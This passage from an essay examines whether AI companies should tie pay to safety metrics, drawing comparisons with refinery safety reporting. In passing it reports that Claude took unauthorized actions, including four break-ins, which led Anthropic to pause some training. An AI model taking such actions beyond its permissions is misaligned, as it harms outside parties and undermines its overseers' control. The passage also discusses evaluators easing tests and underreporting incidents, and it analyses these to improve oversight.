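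Equity makes the effect of any bonus harder to predict. An evaluator with millions of dollars in shares may not think a small bonus is worth lying for, but the shares also give them a reason not to look for incidents, because finding one can slow the company down. Anthropic temporarily paused some AI training and cybersecurity evaluations after its models took unauthorized actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). But it kept looking for incidents, and it published the October report the same month it filed to go public. Large financial stakes evidently don't prevent disclosure, though Anthropic was already under public scrutiny and may have judged that keeping quiet was riskier.

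The people who design the tests may also be paid according to the results. AI evaluation teams often have to write new tests because the old ones become less useful as models improve, so they can make a test easier without breaking any rule, and may not notice they are doing it. A refinery's plant manager, by contrast, can't change the definition of a Tier 1 leak halfway through a bad year. The obvious fix for AI companies is to pay test designers a fixed salary and let someone else decide which tests count.

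Underreporting is easier for an auditor to discover at an AI company than at a refinery. A refinery worker who hides a sprained wrist leaves no record, but an AI company can keep transcripts of almost everything its models do and search them years later. In Anthropic's four break-ins, Claude never tried to conceal the evidence. The auditor still needs the company to keep the transcripts and give access to them.

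Refinery workers have a personal reason to report a gas leak, because it could kill them. An AI company's incidents mostly affect people outside the company, such as the Philadelphia police, so its employees have less to gain from reporting them. They might therefore be more willing than refinery workers to stay quiet for a bonus, even a small one.

### Whether imperfect measures are better than none

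Safety targets are arguably still worth having, because every measure can be gamed and companies have to use some. Without them, nothing would counterbalance an AI company's targets for revenue and release dates, which is the imbalance Maslen and Hopkins warn about. The Baker Panel also preferred using imperfect indicators to waiting a long time for better ones. To use even a flawed measure, someone has to collect the data, and outsiders can then question the results.

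The reply makes a persuasive case for measuring, but a company can measure something without tying pay to it. Directors could review incident counts, evaluation scores and overdue safeguards every quarter and ask managers to explain them. Managers would still have some reason to make the numbers look good, but less than if a formula cut their pay for each incident.

Whether to pay as well should depend on how much harm gaming would do. Suppose a bonus for completing safeguards leads staff to complete 30 more and falsely mark another ten as done. The company is probably still safer, and inspecting a sample would expose many of the false entries. Now suppose a company has 20 incidents a year and finds 16 of them. After it introduces a bonus for having few incidents, greater care reduces the true number to 18, but people search so much less that they find only seven. The number found falls by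 56 percent, although the true number falls by only 10 percent, and the company has nine fewer incidents to learn from.
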